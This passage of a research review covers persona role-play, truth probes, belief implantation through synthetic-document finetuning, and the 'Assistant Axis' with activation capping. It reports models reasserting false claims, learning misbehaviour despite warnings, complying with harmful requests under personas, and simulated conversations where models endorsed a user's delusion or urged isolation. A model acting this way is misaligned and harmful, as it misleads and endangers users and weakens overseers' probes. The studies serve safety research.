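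They then applied eight existing probes to these answers and to the truthful answers the same models gave as the Assistant. To keep the probes from just detecting the persona's system prompt, they also tested them with both kinds of answer placed after that same prompt. Many of the probes then failed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, a probe that relies on asking the model whether it had lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, trained on plain statements with no chat formatting, scored 0.607.

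Von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to instruction-following. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a true answer usually also follows instructions, and a probe meant to detect truth can instead learn to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The researchers tested this with questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama, all but one of the older probes tended to score the wrong answer as the truthful one.

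A probe that partly detects obedience should, if anything, give Darwin's errors a higher score once the model has instructions to be Darwin. The tiny shift after in-character finetuning is therefore stronger evidence of disbelief, and the larger shift after Open Character Training is weaker evidence of belief. A poor probe can also miss a real change, but Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scored 0.92 on ordinary true and false statements in chat format at layer 56.

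Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a better probe, using examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama with both answers under the persona's prompt, and never scored below 0.900 on any of the three models. So while the model is playing a flat-earther, its activations still carry information about which answer is true. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment that models can voice what they represent as false, but it covers only single questions that the Assistant reliably answers correctly.

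Results differ in longer conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B transcripts of conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, a probe for factuality scored false answers to questions about that conversation above true ones, and the model's accuracy on those questions had dropped from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The researchers had trained the probe to keep working when a user tells the model to answer everything with its opposite, so obedience to a simple instruction does not explain the reversal.

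When the transcript was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped each time the speaker changed. Reading a science fiction story that the model had apparently written at the user's request had much less effect. The effect seems to depend on whether the model appears to have held the view itself or only told a story about it.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs, but Sturgeon and colleagues treat much smaller movements in a truth probe as a sign that belief has begun to shift. The two groups must be using "belief" in different senses. One way to reconcile them is to ask how long the change lasts. A person who stops believing in chakras as soon as the conversation turns to someone else's view was probably never convinced. By this standard, Gemma's reversals are temporary,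 and emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a lasting change because it needs no role in the prompt. Whether Open Character Training produces a lasting change will remain unknown until someone tests it with the role removed.

It is also somewhat unclear what any of these probes detect. Joshi et al. (2024) proposed that models learn to recognise truthful and untruthful kinds of speaker, because people who say one false thing tend to say others. A low score might then mean that a statement is typical of an unreliable person, rather than that it is false. Anthropic published tests of implanted beliefs in which prompting alone was enough to make standard truth probes give wrong results. Of the beliefs that researchers implanted with synthetic documents, only the most plausible passed a harder version of the test.

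### Why disbelief does not keep a character quiet

Even with these doubts, there is good evidence that a model can represent a claim as false and still state it fluently in character. Models do this when playing the flat-earther and the lightly trained Darwin. A persona's words depend on what that persona would say, and need not depend on the model's own view. So even if a developer has made the Assistant disbelieve something, the model's other characters may keep saying it.

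However, the separation between performance and belief is a matter of degree, and Open Character Training narrows it. Much lighter training also narrows it in some cases. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, finetuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable. On a questionnaire covering 96 situations, the models then chose replies that fitted this belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even for kinds of reply that the training had not included, such as how the speaker copes or explains events.

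The models' behaviour changed as well. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The trained belief remained when Wu and colleagues gave a model another role. Llama 3.1 8B still showed about three quarters of the effect when they presented the same sentences to it as the thoughts of a man called Sam.

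One of the ten models was Llama 3.3 70B, whose belief about the aether had barely changed after finetuning on 300 answers in Darwin's voice. The results probably differ because Llama was trained on a great deal of physics that contradicts the aether, but has much less settled knowledge about whether it is capable. Wu and colleagues also made every example express the same belief, and the effect weakened when they mixed in a second belief. In-character finetuning may therefore have only a shallow effect on beliefs about well-known facts, but a fairly deep one on a character's view of itself.

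A model's "own" belief can also be tied to a character with a particular name. According to *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, when a model is trained on documents saying that Qwen3 wrongly believes a claim, it acts as if it believes that claim, but only if the system prompt identifies it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs.

Villains worry people mostly because of their aims, not their factual errors. A thief knows who owns the money, so a model can play one without representing anything false as true. Sturgeon and colleagues did include statements about AI taking power from humans in their work on emergent misalignment. Probe scores for the false statements in that category rose by 0.12 on Llama and 0.03 on Qwen 2.5 14B, and fell by 0.10 on Qwen 3 8B, but all three models defended such statements at high rates. A truth probe is a poor way to find out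 whether a model shares a character's aims. Checking whether the model keeps pursuing those aims after the role ends would be more informative.

All of these role-play experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the results may depend heavily on size. Lampinen and colleagues found that internal representations changed little during conversations in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, more in the 12-billion version and most in the 27-billion one. If that trend continues, the most capable models will adapt their representations to a role more than the models tested here, and a probe that works on Llama may give wrong results on them.

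## Does marking text as false or fictional limit what a model learns from it?

Llama 3.3 70B could already tell that the luminiferous aether does not exist before anyone asked it to play Darwin. It learned this from training text that must also have included hoaxes, satire, novels and crank theories. If a model gave false or fictional text less weight as it learned, a villain's speeches would teach it little beyond how villains talk. Developers could then make a harmful document safe to train on by adding a warning to it.

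A model could discount text marked as false or fictional when it reads the text in a prompt or when it trains on it. With the document in its prompt, the model has access to both the warning and the claim when it answers. Training instead adjusts the model's weights to make the document more likely. When a user later asks about the subject, the document is no longer present, and the model answers from the adjusted weights. A model might therefore discount a text's claims while reading it in a prompt but still absorb them in training.

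### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested this with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They used synthetic document finetuning, which finetunes a model on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. The texts treated the claim as true. In some, Reddit users argued about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The researchers then added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

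They finetuned a separate copy of the model for each claim, then asked each copy 50 questions. Some questions were open-ended, some were fill-in-the-blank, and some challenged the model to see whether it was only repeating the claim. The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

| What the model received | Average belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
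| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings and corrections | 39.9% |
| Finetuning on documents that deny the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Finetuning on documents without warnings raised belief in their claims by about 90 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only about 4 points. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model also learned to believe claims that carried warnings.

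Adding more warnings did not reduce belief much, even in a version that stated the claim was false immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned it. Corrections that stated what had really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, worked better. After these corrections, belief remained highest in the claims that were most plausible to begin with.

Only denials inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", came close to solving the problem. The 7% in the table comes from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is not a dentist. In open-ended answers, the finetuned model denied that he was one, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words connected with dentistry, so most of the 7% was probably word association. The comparison is imperfect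 because Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents for this test that discussed each claim as a myth, so more had changed than the position of "not".

### Labels of fiction and warnings about conduct

Mayne and colleagues tried four other kinds of label on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including one marking the claim as fictional and one giving it a 3% chance of being true. Average belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every label. The model learned a claim labelled as fiction about as thoroughly as if the documents had presented it as fact.

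Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. He reused two claims from *Negation Neglect* and added invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. Models finetuned on labelled documents treated the content as fictional in only about 9% of their answers. Models finetuned on unlabelled documents did so in 15% on average, although one very noisy set of results accounts for most of the difference.

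Both experiments used documents that read like news stories or forum threads with a label attached, rather than real fiction. A novel has many other signs that it is fiction, such as a narrator who knows the characters' thoughts, and a model might respond to those. The results show that a label does little to limit what a model learns, but they don't show that models learn novels as fact.

The experiment on behaviour is more relevant to disowned characters. Mayne and colleagues wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, and began each document with a warning that the model should not respond in this way. They finetuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on these as plain documents, without the formatting that marks a live chat. They then questioned the model in an ordinary chat about the kinds of misconduct in the documents. They also asked general questions used to detect emergent misalignment,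 and everyday questions where bad advice could hurt someone.

The model misbehaved about as often as one finetuned on the same conversations without warnings, especially on questions close to the training examples. Although the documents condemned the assistant's conduct, the model acted the same way when speaking as itself. Not every model tested did this, so the effect on behaviour is less reliable than the effect on factual claims.

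This result is consistent with the finding that openly asking for insecure code during training prevents emergent misalignment, because a request, unlike a notice forbidding the conduct, gives the assistant an innocent reason for what it writes. This explanation would fit the persona selection model, although the experiment did not test it.

### How deep the learned belief goes

A high belief rate could mean only that finetuning taught the model to recite a few sentences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues had already examined this possibility in *Believe It or Not* (2025), using 24 false facts and mostly Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the facts were unremarkable, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each fact, they finetuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents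 without warnings, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested belief in much the same three ways that Sturgeon and colleagues later did with personas. One model learned that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test such a model, they had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends indirectly on how hot the ovens run.

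Models finetuned in this way generally applied the false facts they had learned. They mostly stuck to those facts when told that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. Extra reasoning made little difference. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

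Prompting had a much shallower effect than finetuning. When Slocum and colleagues asserted a false fact in a carefully written system prompt, Llama used it in related tasks but often retracted it when challenged. So a model appears to treat a claim from its prompt as provisional, as it might a role, and a claim from finetuning more like knowledge.

The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it, an inconsistency that a single belief rate does not show.

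Before *Negation Neglect*, Slocum and colleagues also tried disclaimers. One said that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer one listed the false details, and another announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three reduced belief only in the most implausible facts. Mayne and colleagues obtained high belief even in outlandish claims, but they used different models and had changed the method to implant beliefs more strongly. So implausibility gives some protection, but stronger training can overcome it.

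### Why training favours the bare claim

The objective used in training helps to explain why a warning can fail. If a document consists of a warning and then a story, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

loss = −log p(warning) − log p(story | warning)

Training penalises the model for predicting the warning badly and for predicting the story badly given the warning. Neither penalty depends on how the model would answer a question about who won the race without a warning. So a model that represents Sheeran as the winner everywhere can reach the same loss as one that represents him as the winner only in documents with warnings. A denial inside the sentence is different because the model has to predict the words "did not win".

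Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the second solution. They finetuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents that said Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 but repeatedly warned that this was false. Alongside these, they trained it on 150 ordinary questions about the claim, with answers from the original model that either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The finetuned model learned to predict the documents while still rejecting the claim. Its loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra questions.

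The researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. The model had found a way to fit the documents without believing them, but further training moved it away from that solution, even though this did not visibly reduce the loss. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that they tend to settle on that solution even when others fit the data equally well. The researchers do not explain where this bias comes from.

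Penman speculates that the warning has too little influence because it contains far fewer tokens than the document. But belief was just as high when documents surrounded every mention of the claim with warnings, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

In a short experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of their paper, they put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to produce the usual full document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. This is probably because it could predict the document from the paragraph in its prompt, so reducing the loss hardly required storing the claim in the weights.

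Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, built a similarly structured training method to make a model believe whatever fact appeared in a tagged part of its prompt. They finetuned models on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document and excluding the tagged text from the loss. At the lowest of three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), the model's belief in the facts rose only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it began to believe them without the tag as well. Supplying a claim in the prompt during training can therefore keep it out of the model's general knowledge, but only if the learning rate is low enough.

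### Training a model to pretend

In the condition closest to role-play, Slocum and colleagues finetuned the model on conversations instead of documents. A system prompt gave the false account, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the account. They suggest that training had changed a part of the model that handles role-play but not the part it uses for telling the truth.

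If they are right, training on a part the model knowingly plays is much safer than training on a text with a disclaimer. That would also help explain why finetuning Llama on answers in Darwin's voice barely changed its view of the aether.

But the system prompt also contained the false account. Mayne and colleagues' unpublished experiment prevented belief by supplying the claim in the prompt, without any pretence, so the instruction to pretend may have contributed little. Slocum and colleagues also put a summary of the account and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary training documents. This lowered belief and eliminated it for the most implausible facts, but some belief in the others remained. They take this to mean that models are less critical of text in document form. The two formats may also have differed in whether the model was trained to predict the false account or only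 given it as context. Telling the model to pretend without first listing the false facts would help separate these explanations.

### Why models still know that Harry Potter is fiction

Every large chat model has learned a lot about Hogwarts and can say that it isn't real, which needs explaining if labels have so little effect. Mayne and colleagues point out that many texts describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. A model can learn directly from thousands of reviews, interviews and encyclopedia entries that the books are novels, so it doesn't have to discount them as it learns their content.

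They have some evidence for this from another unpublished run. Half of the training documents supported the invented claim, and the other half denied it within the sentence that mentioned it. For the more outlandish claims, the model's belief ended up near zero. The model had as much opportunity as before to learn the claim from the supporting documents, but it now also had to predict texts that contradicted it.

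This explanation predicts that a model could learn fiction as fact when few people write about it. An obscure short story, copied to many websites without its title or any commentary, would have no reviews identifying it as fiction. Mayne and colleagues looked for natural cases among retracted scientific papers, which usually carry only a brief notice at the top. In rough early experiments, a model sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These cases are weak evidence because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction and news coverage of it.

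The whole effect may come from small-scale finetuning. Pretraining mixes text on every subject, so a model that repeated a false claim regardless of context would make errors on other text, and training would correct them. The finetuning instead used thousands of documents about one claim. It also trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while the original weights stayed frozen. Adapters might change a model's output more easily than its stored knowledge.

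Some of the evidence goes against this. Mayne and colleagues got stable results across adapter sizes, up to the largest their training service allowed. Slocum and colleagues still implanted beliefs when they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and the beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. But nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would scatter labelled falsehoods through full pretraining and test whether the model learns what the labels mean. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version, with mixed to negative results. The evidence so far is much more about finetuning than about how a model first learned its villains.

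Sometimes a model treated an implanted event as fiction. In another side experiment, a member of the team finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fictional, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected the learning rate had been too low. The documents had no labels, and adding labels to documents about other claims never seemed to make this response much more common. The model seems to have discounted the earthquake because it matched a story it already knew.

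The model correctly learned sentences saying that Sheeran did not win, even though those sentences might also have reasonably made it more suspicious, as any denial might. If a bank announces out of nowhere that it is not about to collapse, its customers may start to worry.

### What remains of a truth filter

These experiments give little support to the idea that a model reliably filters what it learns by whether the text is true. They do show some resistance to implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely each false fact was according to the model before finetuning, and this predicted about 60% of the variation in how well the fact took hold on most of their tests. This resistance protects well-established knowledge, but it does little to stop a model from learning a plausible lie or a claim about a person it has never heard of.

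The apparent reliability of a source had no clear effect either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models believed the false facts about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had earlier found that models can learn to give more weight to sources that have proved reliable. Models may have some of this ability, but it did not stop them from believing the false facts in these documents.

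Training on falsehoods can also weaken a model's judgement about other things. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 unlabelled documents about a single false fact. They then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional, including 24 inventions the model had never encountered, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, and a real counterpart of the same type for each. Each copy's score was the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things, minus the average for the invented ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none.

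| | Real things called real | Invented things called real | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The finetuned models became much more likely to judge unfamiliar names as real, perhaps because the training documents mentioned nonexistent people and institutions as if they were real. They still judged real things to be real. Famous fiction such as Hogwarts and the Death Star was barely affected, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925. This supports the explanation for Harry Potter, since the model had learned from other texts that those things were fictional. The test used one-word judgements from a fairly small model and included no warnings, so it doesn't show how labels would have changed the result. But it suggests that any general sense a model has of what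 is real may be unreliable for filtering new text.

Penman tried to build the missing filter with a method called Goggles, which leaves the documents unlabelled and changes the adjustments that training makes to the weights. A small network learns to edit those adjustments so that the model answers like a copy of itself whose prompt contained the false account and identified it as fictional. With Goggles, models treated the planted content as fictional in 76% to 94% of their answers across four sets of tests, and their general knowledge scores did not fall. A version that attributed the documents to a safety test did slightly better.

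So a model can learn the content of a text together with the fact that it is fictional, at least when something other than the text supplies that fact. Penman has shown this only for adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each kind of label needs its own network, which takes about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips to train, and the method stops working when the learning rate is too low. Goggles also doesn't identify false or fictional documents, so a developer would still have to know which documents the model should not believe. In the longer tests, Penman applied it only to the planted documents, not to the ordinary text mixed in with them.

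## Where does the Assistant sit among a model's other personas?

If labels do so little to keep a character out of a model's weights, a chat model probably contains many characters besides the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) when they played 275 roles with their activations when they answered normally.

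### From 275 roles to one direction

The roles ranged from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. For each one, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts, then combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether the model answering had fully taken on the role, had shown some of its attributes while still calling itself an AI, or had not played it at all.

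Lu and colleagues averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the tokens in the answers that expressed a role. The resulting role vector is a list of several thousand numbers that summarises the model's internal state when it plays, for example, a pirate. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. They calculated a vector for the default Assistant in the same way, from answers to the same questions with no role assigned.

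Principal component analysis finds the main ways in which role vectors differ. If we plotted people's heights and weights as points, the points would spread out most along a line from small people to large ones, because taller people tend to weigh more. That line is the first principal component. The second is the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A point's position along one of these lines is its projection. Role vectors have thousands of coordinates instead of two, but the method is the same. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation among Gemma's role vectors, compared with eight for Qwen's and 19 for Llama's.

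The first component was very similar in all three models. These are some of the roles that aligned most closely with each end of it:

| | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

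Lu and colleagues then projected the default Assistant onto this component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was within 0.03 of the end with the evaluators and tutors. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The Assistant is therefore fairly ordinary on those nine components but extreme on the first, which captures the most variation among personas. One plausible reason for its extreme position is that post-training teaches a model to be calm, methodical and impersonal, while most characters have a distinctive voice and a personal life.

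The design may exaggerate this result. The vectors used to compute the first component included those from partial performances, in which the model still called itself an AI. Some of the spread may reflect how completely the model dropped its AI identity, and the default Assistant would naturally be at one end of that range. The role list also included many fantastical beings. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component again ran from traits expected of the Assistant, such as conscientious and calm, to traits such as flippant and bitter.

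For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

v = (average default activation) − (average of the fully played role vectors)

The Assistant is at one end of this axis by definition, so the evidence for its unusual position comes from the principal components. The two directions are similar, though, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

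*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the further a persona's activations are from the Assistant's, the less often the model claims that persona's text as its own when answering as the Assistant. The correlation is −0.8 or stronger. Style could explain part of it, since a consultant writes more like a chatbot than a ghost does.

### When the directions form

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created this arrangement by giving the Gemma chat model's role-play answers to its base model and repeating the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the two models' vectors for any given role were almost identical. This suggests that the directions come from pretraining. However, the base model was only processing text that the chat model had written. A bard's answers look very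 different from an accountant's, so any competent language model might separate them in the same way. The result doesn't show that the base model would produce these characters unprompted.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took the axis from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, adding a multiple of the vector to the activations as each model wrote. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, they more often described supportive and professional work, such as that of a therapist or a consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore already had a human meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues think that associations such as being an AI came later.

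*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examined 17 published copies of OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in its training, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had either the trait or its opposite, and asked what Alex would do in some situation. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a vector for the trait. They then tested whether adding that vector made the model's text show the trait.

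Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because evil is common online and fairly simple to express, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

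The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they still changed a lot. The model's writing as an evil Alex also changed, with more cruelty for its own sake as pretraining went on. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar, except that vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

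This is better evidence than the Gemma comparison that post-training works with material already in the base model, as the persona selection model predicts. But the four vectors represent traits, not whole characters, and none of them represents the Assistant. A model could have a direction for cruelty very early in training and not be able to write a convincing villain until much later.

### How position on the axis affects behaviour

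Lu and colleagues gave the chat models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as economist or debugger, and asked questions like "Where did you come from?" Without steering, Qwen typically replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant in the economist role, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three models to invent a human life, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, the models often spoke in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role.

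The researchers then tested harmful requests, using 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question from an existing collection whose personas were designed to be likely to comply. Without a persona, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With one, they did so for between 65.3% and 88.5%. A language model scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

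Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, and in most cases the model did not refuse. For example, when Llama played an extremist and was asked how to disrupt companies that damage the environment, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. In the earlier example of a villain who appears in most stories, this would be closer to making the villain less harmful than to making him appear less often. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, perhaps because it was already high.

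Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a similar effect in Qwen 3 32B with a different set of harmful requests in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant cut the share of answers that gave clear and useful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

These experiments moved the activations artificially. Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's natural position on the axis predicts harm. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and in the second they asked a harmful one. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions and recorded the model's position on the axis during its first answer.

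The further that answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the model went on to answer the harmful questions. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between first turns. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when they stayed near the Assistant, but their behavior varied a great deal when they were far from it. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally distant, but the demon was more harmful. Leaving the Assistant's region seems to remove a restraint, and the model's behavior then depends on which character it is playing.

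### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including the ones that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. If *h* is the activation at some layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, then the new activation is

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *h·v* is the projection of the activation onto the axis, and the cap, despite its name, sets a minimum for it. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the axis is (1, 0) and the threshold is 4. An activation of (1, 7) has a projection of 1, so the formula adds 3 along the axis to reach the threshold, giving (4, 7). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, stays the same. An activation of (6, 7) is already above the threshold, so the formula doesn't change it.

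The researchers set the threshold near the default Assistant's average projection and applied it to eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They did not report results for Gemma. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the researchers had compared many settings on the same kinds of test and reported the best. The original rates of harmful answers were between 65% and 88%, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers to about a quarter to a third of the requests.

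Capping may not undo what a model has learned through finetuning. *Social Priors* (2026) finetuned models on different descriptions of how AI users behave, and all four kinds of finetuned model moved away from the Assistant on the published axis. Capping that movement did not change how strongly the models endorsed the world they had been trained on. It also had little effect on how much money they sent to a partner in an economic game, though the average sent by a model trained on antisocial descriptions fell slightly, from $4.01 to $3.29. The models' attitudes apparently did not depend on their movement along the axis.

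The threshold also doesn't carry over between languages. Yoo and colleagues calculated the axis separately in 31 languages. Two independent English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the English axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the Spanish axis and 0.378 to the Swahili one. In every language except English, Qwen's ordinary answers fell below the English threshold, so a cap set in English would alter them even when nothing was wrong. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the closer the model's default state was to the role-playing end. This fits earlier findings that models are less safe in languages with less web text.

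The researchers used machine translations that no human checked, which probably adds noise for the smaller languages. But when they repeated the Swahili run, the two versions agreed at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Chinese didn't fit the general pattern. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, although there is a lot of Chinese text online and a Chinese company developed Qwen. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may be defined partly by rule-following, but they couldn't test this without the training data.

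### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody has assigned it a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal troubles and the nature of AI. Each tested model had 100 conversations per subject with each of three simulated users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved steadily away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user.

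The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, rather than on a gradual drift. The content of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the one before. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. It moved away when users disclosed distress, asked what being an AI feels like or demanded a particular literary voice. A long philosophical conversation may therefore end far from the Assistant mainly because the user keeps sending such messages.

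The researchers also published examples of conversations that went wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe that he was uncovering a new kind of mind and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen told him, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a user in severe distress to cut himself off from the world. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen became more measured, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers selected these examples and used simulated users, so the conversations show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

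Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found features inside a model that may be involved. They studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Two features distinguished the Assistant from a model immersed in a character, a state they called Immersive Simulation Mode. One of the two was active in only 4.3% of ordinary Assistant conversations, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16.2% when the user expressed anger. In such cases the Assistant sometimes added stage directions or spoke theatrically, and suppressing the feature restored its usual manner. Gemma entered the immersed state at once, while a Llama model moved into it over several turns.

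Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold when the user changes the subject. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied the context at various points and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python. The researchers gave one long session to 23 models from ten organisations and rated how much each sounded like an assistant on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler text of equal length.

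The shift was often present at the earliest point measured, rather than building up slowly. Ding and colleagues also measured manner, not harm, and stating a favourite programming language is very different from encouraging someone's delusions. The filler text is an odd comparison, since a model might be especially formal after pages of nonsense. But Ding and colleagues did include frontier models, which Lu and colleagues could not examine because their method needs access to a model's activations.

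### How loosely is a model tied to the Assistant?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model into the Assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. The jump from under 5% harmful answers to over 65% shows that a well-chosen persona can pull a model away. It is little evidence of how easily an ordinary persona does so, because the personas came from a collection designed to produce compliance. The two-turn test is fairer in this respect because its roles were not selected for harm, and it found only a moderate relationship.

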